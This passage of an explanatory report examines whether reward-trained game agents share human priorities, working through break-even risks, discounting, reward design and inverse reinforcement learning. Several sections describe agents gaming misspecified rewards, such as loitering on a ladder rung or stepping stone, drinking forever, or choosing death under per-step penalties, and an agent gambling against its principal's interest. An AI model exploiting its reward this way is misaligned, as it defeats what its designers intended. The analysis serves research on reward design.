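# Do reward-trained game agents share human priorities? Measuring agreement and divergence in complex games

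## Reward-trained agents and three ways to compare them with people

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many repetitions shifts towards actions that score higher. Researchers have trained programs this way to play Atari games, Go and the team strategy game Dota 2, in some cases better than any person. These reward-trained agents also pick up habits that have little to do with winning, such as accepting some risks but not others, or hurrying in one place and waiting in another. This raises the question of whether a person would take the same risks, or would want the agent to take them.

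A simple example is a platform game in which a figure runs and jumps from left to right towards a flag. Partway through a level, the figure reaches a pit of spikes. It can jump over the pit, which takes two seconds and sometimes kills it, or climb around the pit on a row of ledges, which takes twelve seconds and is safe.

The *agent* is the program that presses the buttons. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it picks an action in each situation. After every action the game's code returns a *reward*, which is just a number: plus something for a coin, minus something for a death. An *episode* is one run of play, from the start to whatever ends it. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor*, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay:

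R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible chance outcomes.

The OpenAI tutorial *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* justifies discounting future rewards on the grounds that cash now is better than cash later and that an infinite sum of rewards may not otherwise have a finite value. Discounting also encourages a game agent to hurry, even when the designer has not included a time penalty in the reward, because the reward for reaching the flag shrinks less if the agent gets there sooner. The tutorial adds that practitioners often set up their algorithms to maximise the undiscounted sum and use the discount factor, γ, only when estimating future reward. The γ in a program's settings is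 therefore a poor guide to how patient the finished agent will be.

### Priorities that nobody wrote down

A priority, in the sense that matters here, is what an agent or a person gives up to get something else when both cannot be had, such as time for safety. Real reward functions rarely mention priorities. Kauten (2018), in *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym*, turned the Nintendo game into a training environment with a reward of three terms:

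r = v + c + d

Here v is the change in Mario's horizontal position since the last step, c is a penalty when the game clock ticks, and d is −15 if Mario has just died and 0 otherwise. The code limits the total to between −15 and 15. The reward has no term for coins, enemies, or how much danger a saved second is worth.

Yet the trained agent has to either jump each pit or climb the ledges, and its choices over many pits show how much time it will give up to avoid dying. A priority like survival over speed is emergent in the sense that the designer assigns numbers to events, and training turns them into trade-offs that nobody stated. The trade-offs also depend on conditions outside the reward formula, such as the number of lives. Kauten's package includes single stages with one life and a full game with three, and the death penalty is 15 in both. In a single stage, however, an agent that dies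 also loses the reward for all the ground it would have covered afterwards, while in the full game it can play on after its first death. The same formula would therefore probably produce a more cautious agent in the single stage, and a different *break-even risk*, the probability of dying at which the jump and the ledges are worth the same.

The Farama Foundation's *MO-Supermario* makes the gap easy to see because it keeps five rewards separate, for progress, elapsed time, dying (−25), collecting coins (+100) and killing enemies. Someone has to combine them into one number before an ordinary algorithm can maximise it. If a trainer simply adds them up, the coin reward is as large as four death penalties, which probably doesn't match anyone's priorities.

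A reward and a priority are different kinds of thing. *Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the measure of how well things went from the states of the world that an agent's actions aim at. The reward is such a measure, while priorities belong to the policy the agent learns. Training can be imperfect, so an agent that never stumbled on the ledges will jump the spikes every time, even if the ledges would earn more reward.

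### Human play, human judgement and the designer's intent

Suppose the trained agent jumps whenever its chance of landing on the spikes is below one in ten. Whether that agrees with people depends on which of three human standards we use. *Human play* is what people do in the game, which we can measure by giving them a controller at the same pit and counting their jumps. *Human judgement* is what people approve of when asked, perhaps after watching a recording. *Designer's intent* is what the maker of the reward wanted.

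The three comparisons can give different results for a single jump. A player may always climb the ledges because she can't reliably make the jump and hates starting again, yet still approve of an agent that jumps over the spikes. The designer may have added the penalty for dying so that the agent would learn to use the ledges. In that case, the agent's jump differs from how she plays, agrees with her judgement and defeats the designer's purpose.

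There is evidence from driving that how people act can differ from what they approve of. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a simulator and invited them back later as passengers. Each student rode with four driving styles, including their own, without being told that one was theirs. They typically preferred a more defensive style than their own. They also tended to think the style they preferred was theirs, but there was little correlation between the style they thought was theirs and how they had driven. The study was small and used a classroom projector, and sitting in the passenger seat may itself change what a person wants. The students also preferred more caution than they had shown, whereas the timid player who likes a bold run prefers less. Even so, the result weakens the case for the common shortcut of recording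 what people do and treating it as what they want done.

Intent is the hardest of the three to observe, since designers seldom write it down, but Kauten's documentation gives the objective as moving as far right as possible, as fast as possible, without dying. Read literally, "without dying" is a condition, but the reward formula only deducts 15 points for a death. Leaving the clock and discounting aside, a run that covers 1,000 units and ends in death earns 985, more than the 900 earned by a run that covers 900 units and survives.

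Each standard also depends on whom researchers ask or watch. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which compares people with agents built on language models in unfamiliar games, recruited and paid 21 to 30 college students per game, with added rewards for the highest scores. It then compared the agents with the top one, three and five players by score. That is sensible for studying how well people can learn a game, but "human play" there means the play of a few strong students with money at stake. They may treat a pit of spikes quite differently from someone playing casually at home.

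### Skill, style and priorities

An agent can resemble people in *skill*, *style* or *priorities*. Skill is how well it does by the game's own measure, such as score, win rate or levels cleared. Style is how it plays, such as the rhythm of its movements, the route it usually takes, or whether it pauses at an edge.

Two players can be equally skilled and still differ on the other two comparisons. Suppose the level takes 40 seconds with the jump and 50 with the ledges, and the jump fails one time in five. A failed run also takes 40 seconds. In an hour, a player who always jumps makes 90 attempts, finishing 72 and dying in the other 18. A player who always climbs makes 72 attempts and finishes them all. Measured by levels completed per hour, the two are equally skilled.

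Something similar happens with real agents. *Assessing Video Game Balance using Autonomous Agents* (2023) reports scores for an action game called Batkill, counted as bats killed minus hits taken. In one version of the game the expert-level human median was −36, and one reward-trained agent's was −40. The agent nonetheless jumped and attacked constantly, whether or not an enemy was near, and kept doing so after the experimenters had put a penalty for it into the reward. In their view no human player would ever play like that. (The near-tie is specific to that version; in another the human median was 78 and the agent's 18.)

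The most careful evidence comes from chess. Chess programs are often weakened so that people can beat them, but weakening a program to an amateur's level does not make it play like an amateur. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested 15 versions of the engine Stockfish, each limited to a different depth of search. The stronger versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones. Leela, an engine that learns by reinforcement from games against itself, matched human moves more often than the weakened Stockfish did, but about equally often for weak and strong players, so it was not capturing any particular level of play. The researchers got models that peaked near a chosen rating only by training on records of human games, a form of *behaviour cloning*, in which a policy copies recorded human actions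 without any reward. Rautureau (2026), in *Human-Like Game-Playing Agents Beyond Behavioural Alignment*, also distinguishes human-level agents from human-like ones.

An agent that wins more often can seem less human. In a human-likeness test, people watch or play with agents and say which seem human. In the test in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), five of the 15 participants chose a purely reward-trained agent that had won 1.1% of its episodes against human teams, and only one chose a scripted agent that had won 13.3%.

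Style and priorities are harder to separate. Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, holds that style exists only where there is more than one viable option, and that it includes the path as well as the outcome. That definition is broad enough to include priorities, but the distinction is still useful because a difference in style may do no harm, whereas a difference in priorities changes what gets sacrificed. A single choice often doesn't show which of the two explains it. Someone who climbs the ledges may be doing it for safety or may just like ledges. Seeing whether she still climbs them when it takes a full minute would make the reason clearer.

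*Behavioural alignment* is the literature's usual term for agreement between an agent's choices and a human standard, measured from behaviour, but authors use it for different things. Rautureau applies it to mimicry of human play, whether move by move, over sequences of moves, or in overall statistics such as the length of a game. *Reason to Play* (2026) compares people with large reasoning models, which are language models trained further to reason at length before answering. Its two main measures are the number of steps before the first win on a level and the average level reached as steps accumulate. Both track how fast a player learns, so a match on them shows similar skill but doesn't show whether people and models would take the same risks to save time.

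### What makes a game complex

Anyone can work out the best choice on paper when there is one pit and two routes, but the trade-off is much harder to isolate in a complex game.

Long horizons make an agent's priorities harder to infer. At a γ of 0.99, a reward a thousand steps away counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of its original value, so a distant flag barely affects what the agent does now, and an observer can no longer tell what a given risk was for. Having several goals multiplies the trade-offs. Farama's five quantities form ten pairs, each with its own trade-off rate, and Lin notes that the ranking of goals may shift with context. Hidden information also makes behavior harder to interpret. OpenAI's tutorial distinguishes the full state of the world from the agent's observation of it, which may leave things out. If an agent jumps onto spikes it could not see, the jump does not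 show that it prefers danger. A person and an agent at the same spot may also see different things.

In a multiplayer game, players may have to weigh their own gain against someone else's loss, a choice that doesn't arise when playing alone. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) used one such game, Coins, for its experiments. Two players, each assigned a colour, walk around a small room picking up coins of both colours. Under the standard rules, a player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

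### Behaviour or approval as the yardstick

Many researchers aim to match human behaviour. McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that people will keep working alongside machines in many fields even after the machines surpass them, because of long transitions, legal requirements for oversight, or plain enjoyment. Algorithms that approach problems very differently from people are hard to learn from and may be dangerous to follow. They therefore want algorithms to match human decisions case by case, since two decision-makers with the same overall accuracy may still make very different choices. Behavioural data are also plentiful. People played over a billion chess games online in 2019, with positions, moves and thinking times all recorded. Behaviour is also less affected by a problem that McKee and colleagues point out with questionnaires, where participants may give the answers they think the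 experimenter wants.

Recorded play reflects more than players' priorities within the game. Rautureau observes that people do not play solely to win, and that they sometimes hold back to entertain an opponent or to avoid angering one. People also play in different ways, so an average over many players may match none of them. If half the players always jump the spikes and half never do, the "average player" jumps half the time. *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (2024), a study of the combat game Bleeding Edge, found that among people playing the same character, some leaned towards exploring and others towards going straight for the objective. The AI agents overlapped too much to be sorted this way. Recorded play also includes mistakes. A beginner who dies on the spikes was trying to clear them, so an agent that reproduced her death rate would be copying her mistakes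 rather than her priorities.

The rival view is that only people's approval of an agent's behaviour matters, because they have to live with it, and not how they would have played themselves. McKee and colleagues give this view some support. They trained selfish and prosocial agents for Coins, made a steady and an error-prone version of each, and ran three studies with 501 participants in all. An agent's perceived warmth and competence predicted participants' preferences better than the score did. In the first study, participants favoured both prosocial agents over both selfish ones. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the error-prone one, which makes sense because it takes fewer of their coins.

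Approval is also an imperfect measure because it depends on what people notice, and the passengers in the driving study could not reliably recognise their own driving. It is also easier to approve of a risky jump when someone else's character will be the one to land on the spikes if it fails.

The right measure depends partly on what the agent is for. A studio that uses agents to estimate how long its game will last needs them to play as its customers do, mistakes included. For an agent that acts on a player's behalf, her approval matters more. But evidence from behaviour and evidence of approval are closer than the dispute suggests. In their third study, McKee and colleagues had 301 people play one round with an agent and then choose, with pay at stake, whether to play another round with it or alone. That choice is a behaviour that measures approval. Similarly, in the pit example, a player's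 own jumps are evidence of how people play, while her decision to hand the controller to an agent that jumps is evidence of her judgement.

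## How a reward function decides between survival and speed

Whoever writes a reward function also sets a break-even risk, which is the highest risk an agent would accept if training found the best possible policy. Real training may not find that policy. The break-even risk takes only a few lines of algebra to calculate, but people who write reward functions usually don't work it out.

### A worked example

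Suppose the flag stands just beyond the pit, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. Nothing else adds or subtracts reward, and the agent has one life. The safe route takes 40 steps with a 1% risk of death, and the fast route takes 20 steps with a risk of p.

The flag is the only source of reward, so every term of the discounted return is zero except the one for the moment of arrival, and arriving after n steps is worth γⁿ. Multiplying by the chance of arriving gives the expected return of each route:

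Safe route: 0.99 × γ⁴⁰

Fast route: (1 − p) × γ²⁰

The break-even risk is the p that makes these equal. Dividing both by γ²⁰ leaves 1 − p = 0.99 × γ²⁰, so

p = 1 − 0.99 × γ²⁰

- With γ = 1, γ²⁰ is 1 and p is 1%. Arriving early is worth nothing extra, so the fast route has to be as safe as the slow one.
- With γ = 0.999, γ²⁰ is about 0.980, and p = 1 − 0.970, or about 3%.
- With γ = 0.99, γ²⁰ is about 0.818, and p = 1 − 0.810, or about 19%.

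If death also carries a penalty of 1, equal to the prize and counted at the step when the route would have ended, the safe route is worth (0.99 − 0.01) × γ⁴⁰ and the fast route is worth (1 − p − p) × γ²⁰. The two routes are worth the same when 1 − 2p = 0.98 × γ²⁰. With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is about 0.802, so the agent will accept a risk of death of up to about 10% on the fast route, roughly half what it would accept without the penalty.

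Larger penalties further reduce the risk the agent will accept to save 20 steps, to about 2.5% for a penalty of 10 and 1% for a penalty of 99. But at 99 the safe route has an expected value of zero, because a 99% chance of winning 1 offsets a 1% chance of losing 99. With any larger penalty, an agent that can stand still at the edge of the pit does best by never crossing. At this γ, any penalty small enough to make crossing worthwhile therefore leaves the agent willing to take more than a 1% risk to save those steps.

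The discount applies per decision, so the break-even risk also depends on how often the agent acts. If it acts twice as often in the same game, the two routes take 80 and 40 steps, and without a death penalty the break-even risk rises from 19% to about 34%. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox advises against discounting in the definition of any task that has a natural end, partly because people do not evaluate outcomes that way. The learning algorithm has a separate discount factor, usually 0.99 or lower in the deep-learning papers Knox has seen, so the agent may learn to hurry even if the task definition has no discount.

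### Costs, bonuses, spare lives and clocks

Setting γ back to 1 makes the other influences easier to see. A penalty of 0.005 per step takes 0.2 off the return from the safe route and 0.1 off the return from the fast one, which raises the break-even risk from 1% to 11%. A bonus for each step survived has the opposite effect. At only 0.0005 per step, the 20 extra steps on the safe route add 0.01, which exactly offsets its 1% risk, so the fast route breaks even only if it has no risk. With a larger bonus, the agent does better on the safe route even when the fast one has no risk, and better still if it waits by the flag until time has nearly run out.

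Knox points out that adding the same small amount to the reward at every step leaves the best policy unchanged only if all the ways of playing on from a given state last equally long. That is rarely true in a game with a goal or a way to die. A penalty per step can even make dying the best option. If 300 steps remain and each carries a penalty of 0.005, an agent that finishes loses 1.5 and gains 1, so with no penalty for dying it does best by jumping onto the nearest spikes.

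Spare lives have a surprisingly large effect. Go back to γ = 0.99 with no penalty, and let a first death return the agent to the edge of the pit with one life left. That second attempt is worth 0.662 by the safe route. The two routes are now equal when

γ²⁰ × (1 − p + 0.662p) = γ⁴⁰ × (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.662)

which puts p at about 55%. On its last life the same agent goes back to 19%. Anyone who watches it without noting how many lives it has left will see recklessness in one run and care in the next, though its reward has stayed the same.

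A time limit can remove the choice between the safe route and the jump, because the safe route earns nothing when fewer than 40 steps remain. Without a death penalty, any chance of success then justifies the jump. With a penalty of 1, the agent jumps at any risk below 50%, provided that running out of time carries no penalty.

How the training code handles the end of an episode also affects whether an agent favors survival or speed. Training code often stops a run after a fixed number of steps for convenience, although the game would have continued. Knox advises counting the future as worth zero only after a true ending, such as a death or a win, and otherwise adding the estimated value of the state in which the run stopped. If the code treats every stop as a true ending, the agent learns to rush to meet a deadline that the game does not have.

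Knox also warns about clipping, in which the learning code limits rewards to a fixed range. His example is a reward of 1 for arriving and −1,000,000 for a collision. If the code clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty becomes the same size as the arrival reward, though the designer may believe it is large enough to prevent almost all collisions. The Mario environment described earlier limits each step's total reward to between −15 and 15, so raising its death penalty from 15 to 50 would have almost no effect.

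### Testing a reward function against a person's gambles

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) turns this kind of calculation into a test. A reward function ranks outcomes by their return and gambles over outcomes by their expected return. People can rank the same outcomes and gambles, and any disagreement with the reward function's ranking points to a fault in the reward.

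Knox and colleagues compare three outcomes: a drive that crashes halfway, a car that stays parked, and a drive that arrives. They first check whether a reward function ranks the parked car above the crash, assuming that anyone affected would rather leave the car parked than send it towards a certain crash. Knox's slides show how easily a reward function can fail this check. A car that earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 for crashing ends with 3, while the parked car has 0. Of the nine published driving rewards that Knox and colleagues could check this way, seven gave the crash the higher return.

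The second check looks for the gamble that is worth exactly as much as staying parked. Writing G for the return of an outcome and q for the probability of a crash,

G(parked) = (1 − q) × G(arrival) + q × G(crash)

and solving for q gives the break-even risk:

q = (G(arrival) − G(parked)) / (G(arrival) − G(crash))

In an example from the slides, arriving earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing earns −50. These rewards rank the outcomes correctly, but q is 10/60, so they favour driving over staying parked even if nearly one trip in six ends in a crash.

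Knox and colleagues converted each reward function's break-even point into kilometres per collision and compared it with accident rates for American drivers. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even the strictest allowed a crash rate 2,000 times the researchers' estimate for that teenager. They treat the human figures as rough bounds on what American society accepts, since the law lets sober 16-year-olds drive and forbids drunk ones. The comparison therefore uses what people do as evidence of what they approve of, which is reasonable here only because the gap is so large.

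The method also applies to games. In the worked example, the ledges replace the parked car, and death and success on the fast route are the other two outcomes. The formula gives the same 19%. Knox and colleagues give their own game example, in which an agent can either finish a level for certain or first try for extra points and risk running out of time.

The Farama Foundation's Mario environment gives a sharper example, if a trainer simply adds up its rewards. A coin adds 100 and a death subtracts 25. Late in a level, with little else left to gain or lose, the agent should go after a coin unless its risk of dying exceeds 100/125, or 80%. Few players would take a risk that high for one coin on their last life, though some might with several lives left. Researchers could easily ask players what they would do, or count how often they go for the coin.

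Choosing the outcomes for the test takes more thought in a game. One of the nine driving rewards came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it. A player may well prefer crashing halfway round the track to sitting on the starting line, which is no fun. The safe option therefore has to be one that a player would seriously consider, like the ledges.

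If a reward is as cautious as people are, the agent may also struggle to learn. Early in training it dies on most of its jumps, so a heavy death penalty may teach it not to jump yet. That is correct at its current skill, but it may then never practise enough to improve. Knox and colleagues answer that the trainer can start from a competent policy, or begin with a light penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent gets better. With either method, the final reward still reflects the intended trade-off.

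### When running out of resources ends the game

In many games, an agent dies when it runs out of something, such as health or money, so its current stock changes which risks are worth taking. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses this with a *survival bandit*. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between actions with random payoffs. In the survival version, payoffs raise or lower a budget b, and play ends if the budget reaches zero. The agent tries to collect as much as it can over a fixed number of rounds.

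The agent can't lose more than it has, so a payoff R counts as R or −b, whichever is larger. The value of an action then has two parts:

value = expected payoff, with losses capped at b + expected value of the remaining rounds, counted as zero after ruin

The cap makes a bad outcome less harmful to an agent with little to lose, which favours risk. The second part favours safety because a ruined agent loses everything it could still have gained. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the balance depends on the budget and the number of rounds left.

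- With a large enough budget, the agent simply takes the action with the highest average payoff. The budget it needs for this shrinks as the end approaches.
- With a small budget and many rounds left, it takes the action most likely to keep it in play, even at a lower average payoff. The longer the future, the smaller the gain in safety that justifies this.
- With a small budget and few rounds left, it takes the action with the best upside and ignores how bad the downside is.

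One of their examples has two coins. The silver coin always pays $1, and the gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so silver is safer and pays more on average. But a player with $1 and one round left ends with $2 by choosing silver, and with either $11 or nothing by choosing gold, an average of $5.50. With three rounds left, starting with gold is still slightly better, averaging about $6.88 against $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds left, silver is the right first choice because it guarantees at least $11, while losing the first gold flip would end the game.

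An agent can therefore look timid early in a game and desperate near the end, even if its reward has no term for risk. Experiments can test whether people shift in the same way, and a later section describes one that uses a maze with a predator in it.

The same cap can create a conflict between the agent and its *principal*, the person it acts for. The agent's losses stop at zero, but the principal may have to pay the rest, as when a trading program goes bankrupt and leaves its owner with the debts. A conflict can also arise when the principal wants a business to last for years but the agent plans only a few rounds ahead. When its budget is low, such an agent takes gambles that the principal would not.

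Raising the penalty for the disaster doesn't help, because the agent counts the loss as no more than its budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the principal has to make another action more attractive, and that she can be sure of success only if that action's possible outcomes don't overlap with those of the dangerous one. The death penalty in an ordinary game reward usually has no such cap, and in the pit example raising it did make the agent more careful. But clipping the reward brings the problem back, because the agent never receives the part of the penalty beyond the limit.

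The model is much simpler than most games. Its single resource is both the score and what keeps the agent alive, whereas a player in a platform game can have many points and still be one hit from death. It also assumes that the agent knows all the odds and calculates perfectly. As an informal check, Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the coin game to five language models. The three large reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold with three rounds left and silver with ten, as the theory predicts. When told to answer quickly, they chose silver in the three-round game too, as did the two models without extended reasoning. The researchers don't present this as statistical evidence. The prompt also told the models to maximise expected returns, so their answers are better evidence of their arithmetic than of their attitude to risk. The arithmetic was also inconsistent.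 In the ten-round game Gemini subtracted the full $10 loss, although in its three-round answer it had capped the loss at the money the player had.

### How designers choose the numbers

Designers could do these calculations before training, but most work by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, watch it play and adjust the numbers until the behaviour looks right. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. The method has some merit, since designers who watch the agent can correct the formula when it doesn't match their intent. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving rewards and suggest that trial and error had probably removed them.

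Booth and colleagues tested the practice in a small grid game called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water is in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. The designer sets four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

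In one experiment, agents were trained on 5,196 different rewards, which were then ranked by the true score that resulted. Changing only the discount factor (γ) from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One reward that did well at 0.8 scored at least four times worse at 0.99. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect in most comparisons. A reward tuned by watching one agent may therefore produce quite different behaviour in an agent with a different discount factor or learning algorithm.

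They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to design a reward and train an agent. For 83% of the submitted rewards, the best policy matched the true task when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but this fell to 47% when they were in opposite corners. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the adjacent-corner layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one standard algorithm.

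The interviews suggest why. Most participants (83%) scored each situation separately by how good it was to be in. One gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for both hungry and thirsty. Because rewards add up over time, a ranking that looks sensible can still lead to bad behavior. An agent standing at the water collects 0.3 at nearly every step, while walking to the food risks repeated −1s, so the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. For this reason, another participant warned during the session against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for it.

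This was one toy game and a one-hour task, so the failure rates may not carry over to a studio with months to work, but the mistake probably does. The mistake is choosing a death penalty of −15 or −25 because it sounds bad enough, without working out how many steps or coins add up to the same amount.

### Means rewarded as ends

The participant rewarded drinking directly, although water matters in Hungry Thirsty only because it lets the agent eat. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a small mistake of this kind can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

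Their example has three states: a common state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount M. The agent has to cross the stepping stone to reach the goal, and then it returns to the common state, where it usually waits a long time before it can try again. Suppose M is 20 and the wait averages 100 steps. Each loop takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or roughly 0.19 per step, which is the highest average possible.

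Now suppose the designer, knowing that the stepping stone leads to the goal, gives it a reward of 1 instead of −1, still only a twentieth of the goal's reward. Going round the loop earns 21 per 102 steps, about 0.21 per step, but standing on the stepping stone earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there and never reaches the goal again. Under the true reward, it earns −1 per step, the lowest possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example the same happens for any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

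They name two features that make a task vulnerable. The states with high reward are hard to revisit, and some state on the way to them is easy to occupy repeatedly, although it earns little in itself. Games often have both. A level ends when the player reaches the flag, so the agent can collect that reward only once, but it can stand on a ledge until time runs out. A bonus for staying alive has the same flaw. Survival is mostly a means to finishing the level, and rewarding it directly can lead the agent to loiter by the flag instead of finishing.

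The error also arises when a program learns its reward from people's choices between short clips of play. People tend to favour a clip that ends in a promising position, and a standard learning method counts that promise as reward already earned. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where the player must pass a ladder to fetch a key, an agent trained on a reward learned this way climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues caution that their theorem covers only the three-state example and that their definition of the confusion is probably too strict to fit real games exactly. The ladder example therefore illustrates the error but doesn't establish how common it is.

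Designers reward steps toward the goal because an agent may otherwise wander for a very long time before it first reaches the flag. Knox's slides list methods that add such rewards without changing the best policy. In the best known, potential-based shaping, the agent gains a little reward for moving to a more promising position and loses it on moving back, so it can't gain reward by going up and down the ladder or waiting at the top. This preserves whatever trade-off the original reward contained, including an unintended break-even risk of 19%.

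## Inferring priorities from choices, and the limits of doing so

Researchers have to infer the break-even risk from choices, for both people and trained agents. People have no reward function from which to calculate it, and an agent may not follow the break-even risk its reward implies.

### From choices to an exchange rate

A single jump reveals little. If a player takes a jump that saves 20 steps and adds 5 percentage points to her risk of dying, the most it suggests is that she would accept 5 points for 20 steps. A researcher therefore offers her many pits, varying both the steps saved and the extra risk, and records which route she takes at each. People are not perfectly consistent, so the usual tool is a logistic choice model, which predicts how likely she is to jump:

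P(jump) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aT − bD))

Here T is the number of steps saved and D is the extra risk in percentage points. We fit the model by finding the weights a and b that make her recorded choices most probable. When aT equals bD, she jumps half the time. The ratio b/a is her *exchange rate*, the number of steps she would give up to avoid one point of risk.

In an invented example, one chooser has a = 0.09 and b = 0.10. When the jump saves 20 steps, she takes it 69% of the time at 10 extra points of risk, half the time at 18 and 23% of the time at 30. She values avoiding a point of risk at 0.10/0.09, or about 1.1 steps. A second chooser has the same a, but her b is 0.90. For the same 20-step saving, she jumps half the time at only 2 extra points, so she values avoiding a point at 10 steps.

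Only the ratio of the weights can be compared between choosers. Someone with weights of 0.045 and 0.05 has the same exchange rate as the first chooser but is less consistent, jumping 60% of the time at 10 points instead of 69%. A chooser's consistency and the size of her rewards affect behaviour only through their product (*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A larger b therefore doesn't show that an agent cares more about dying than a person does, because the agent may just be more consistent.

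Adding a constant to aT − bD accounts for a player who likes jumping or ledges regardless of the stakes. Many trained agents always take the action they rate highest, which makes the fitted weights grow without limit. With such an agent, the researcher can instead raise the risk until the agent changes route and calculate the exchange rate from that point.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In a full game every button press is a choice, and its consequences may come much later. *Inverse reinforcement learning* handles this by working back from observed choices to a reward function that would explain them. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem. A typical algorithm starts with a candidate reward function, calculates how likely a nearly optimal player would be to take the recorded actions under it, and adjusts the function.

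Economists have long worked on the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived at the same formula:

P(action) = e^(Q(action)/σ) / sum of e^(Q/σ) over all available actions

Q is the value of an action, including the discounted value of everything that follows, and σ is the amount of noise. With two actions, this is the formula for the pit. The fields differ over where the noise comes from. Economists assume a person always takes her best option, for reasons the observer can only partly see, while machine-learning researchers usually build the randomness into the chooser's own objective.

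Rawat and Rust's largest example is Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied tasks closer to the spikes. They analysed 52 people crossing a simulated road with a 30-second limit, who gained points for finishing early and lost points for collisions. They also analysed 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway, where speed scored points and a crash ended the run.

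The same methods work on a trained agent, with two advantages. A researcher can run it through as many pits as she likes, and she knows which reward it was trained on. If its choices imply a different exchange rate from the one she calculates from that reward, either training did not reach the best policy or her model of the agent is wrong.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell called the central difficulty *degeneracy*, meaning that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward leaves all the trade-offs unchanged.

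The pit example shows a more troublesome kind of ambiguity. Suppose an agent jumps whenever its risk of dying is below about 10%. At least three reward functions would explain this. All three give a reward of 1 for reaching the flag. The table shows the break-even risk for each when the fast route takes 20 steps and the ledges carry a 1% risk of death.

| Reward | Jump saves 20 steps | Jump saves 100 steps |
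|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99, death costs 1 | 10% | 32% |
| γ = 0.995, death costs nothing | 10% | 40% |
| γ = 1, each step costs 0.005 | 11% | 51% |

The three are almost indistinguishable at the original pit, but a longer detour separates them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a general version of this for choosers who act with some noise. An observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching them pursue the same reward under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Researchers can vary the environment by building more levels, though they can't change a player's discounting.

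### Mistakes or preferences

Observing more levels does not solve a deeper problem, which is that behaviour alone does not show whether a player failed by mistake or on purpose. When a player jumps at the spikes and dies, she may have wanted to cross and misjudged the jump, or she may have wanted to die. People generally assume the first, but her behaviour fits both explanations.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models an agent as a reward and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward into actions, biases included. It proves that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. Three different planners, for example, could produce the same behaviour. One ignores the reward and just does what the agent did. Another is perfectly rational and has a reward of 1 for each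 action the agent took. A third always picks the worst available action and has a reward of −1 for each action the agent took.

When several explanations fit the same behavior, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, because absurd pairs of planner and reward are among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the sensible explanation also gives one that is about as simple. A player who is trying to lose and is bad at it would behave the same as one who is trying to win and is good at it, on every possible game level.

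The argument about simplicity depends on measuring it in a "reasonable" programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that nobody has settled what "reasonable" means. They also accept that inverse reinforcement learning does well on many well-specified problems. They conclude that the researcher has to supply a normative assumption, which the data cannot provide. Few would dispute the assumption that players don't usually want to die. It is harder to say whether someone who takes a 15% risk to save 20 steps is impatient or just bad at judging odds, and measuring priorities requires telling the two apart.

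### Wrong models of the chooser

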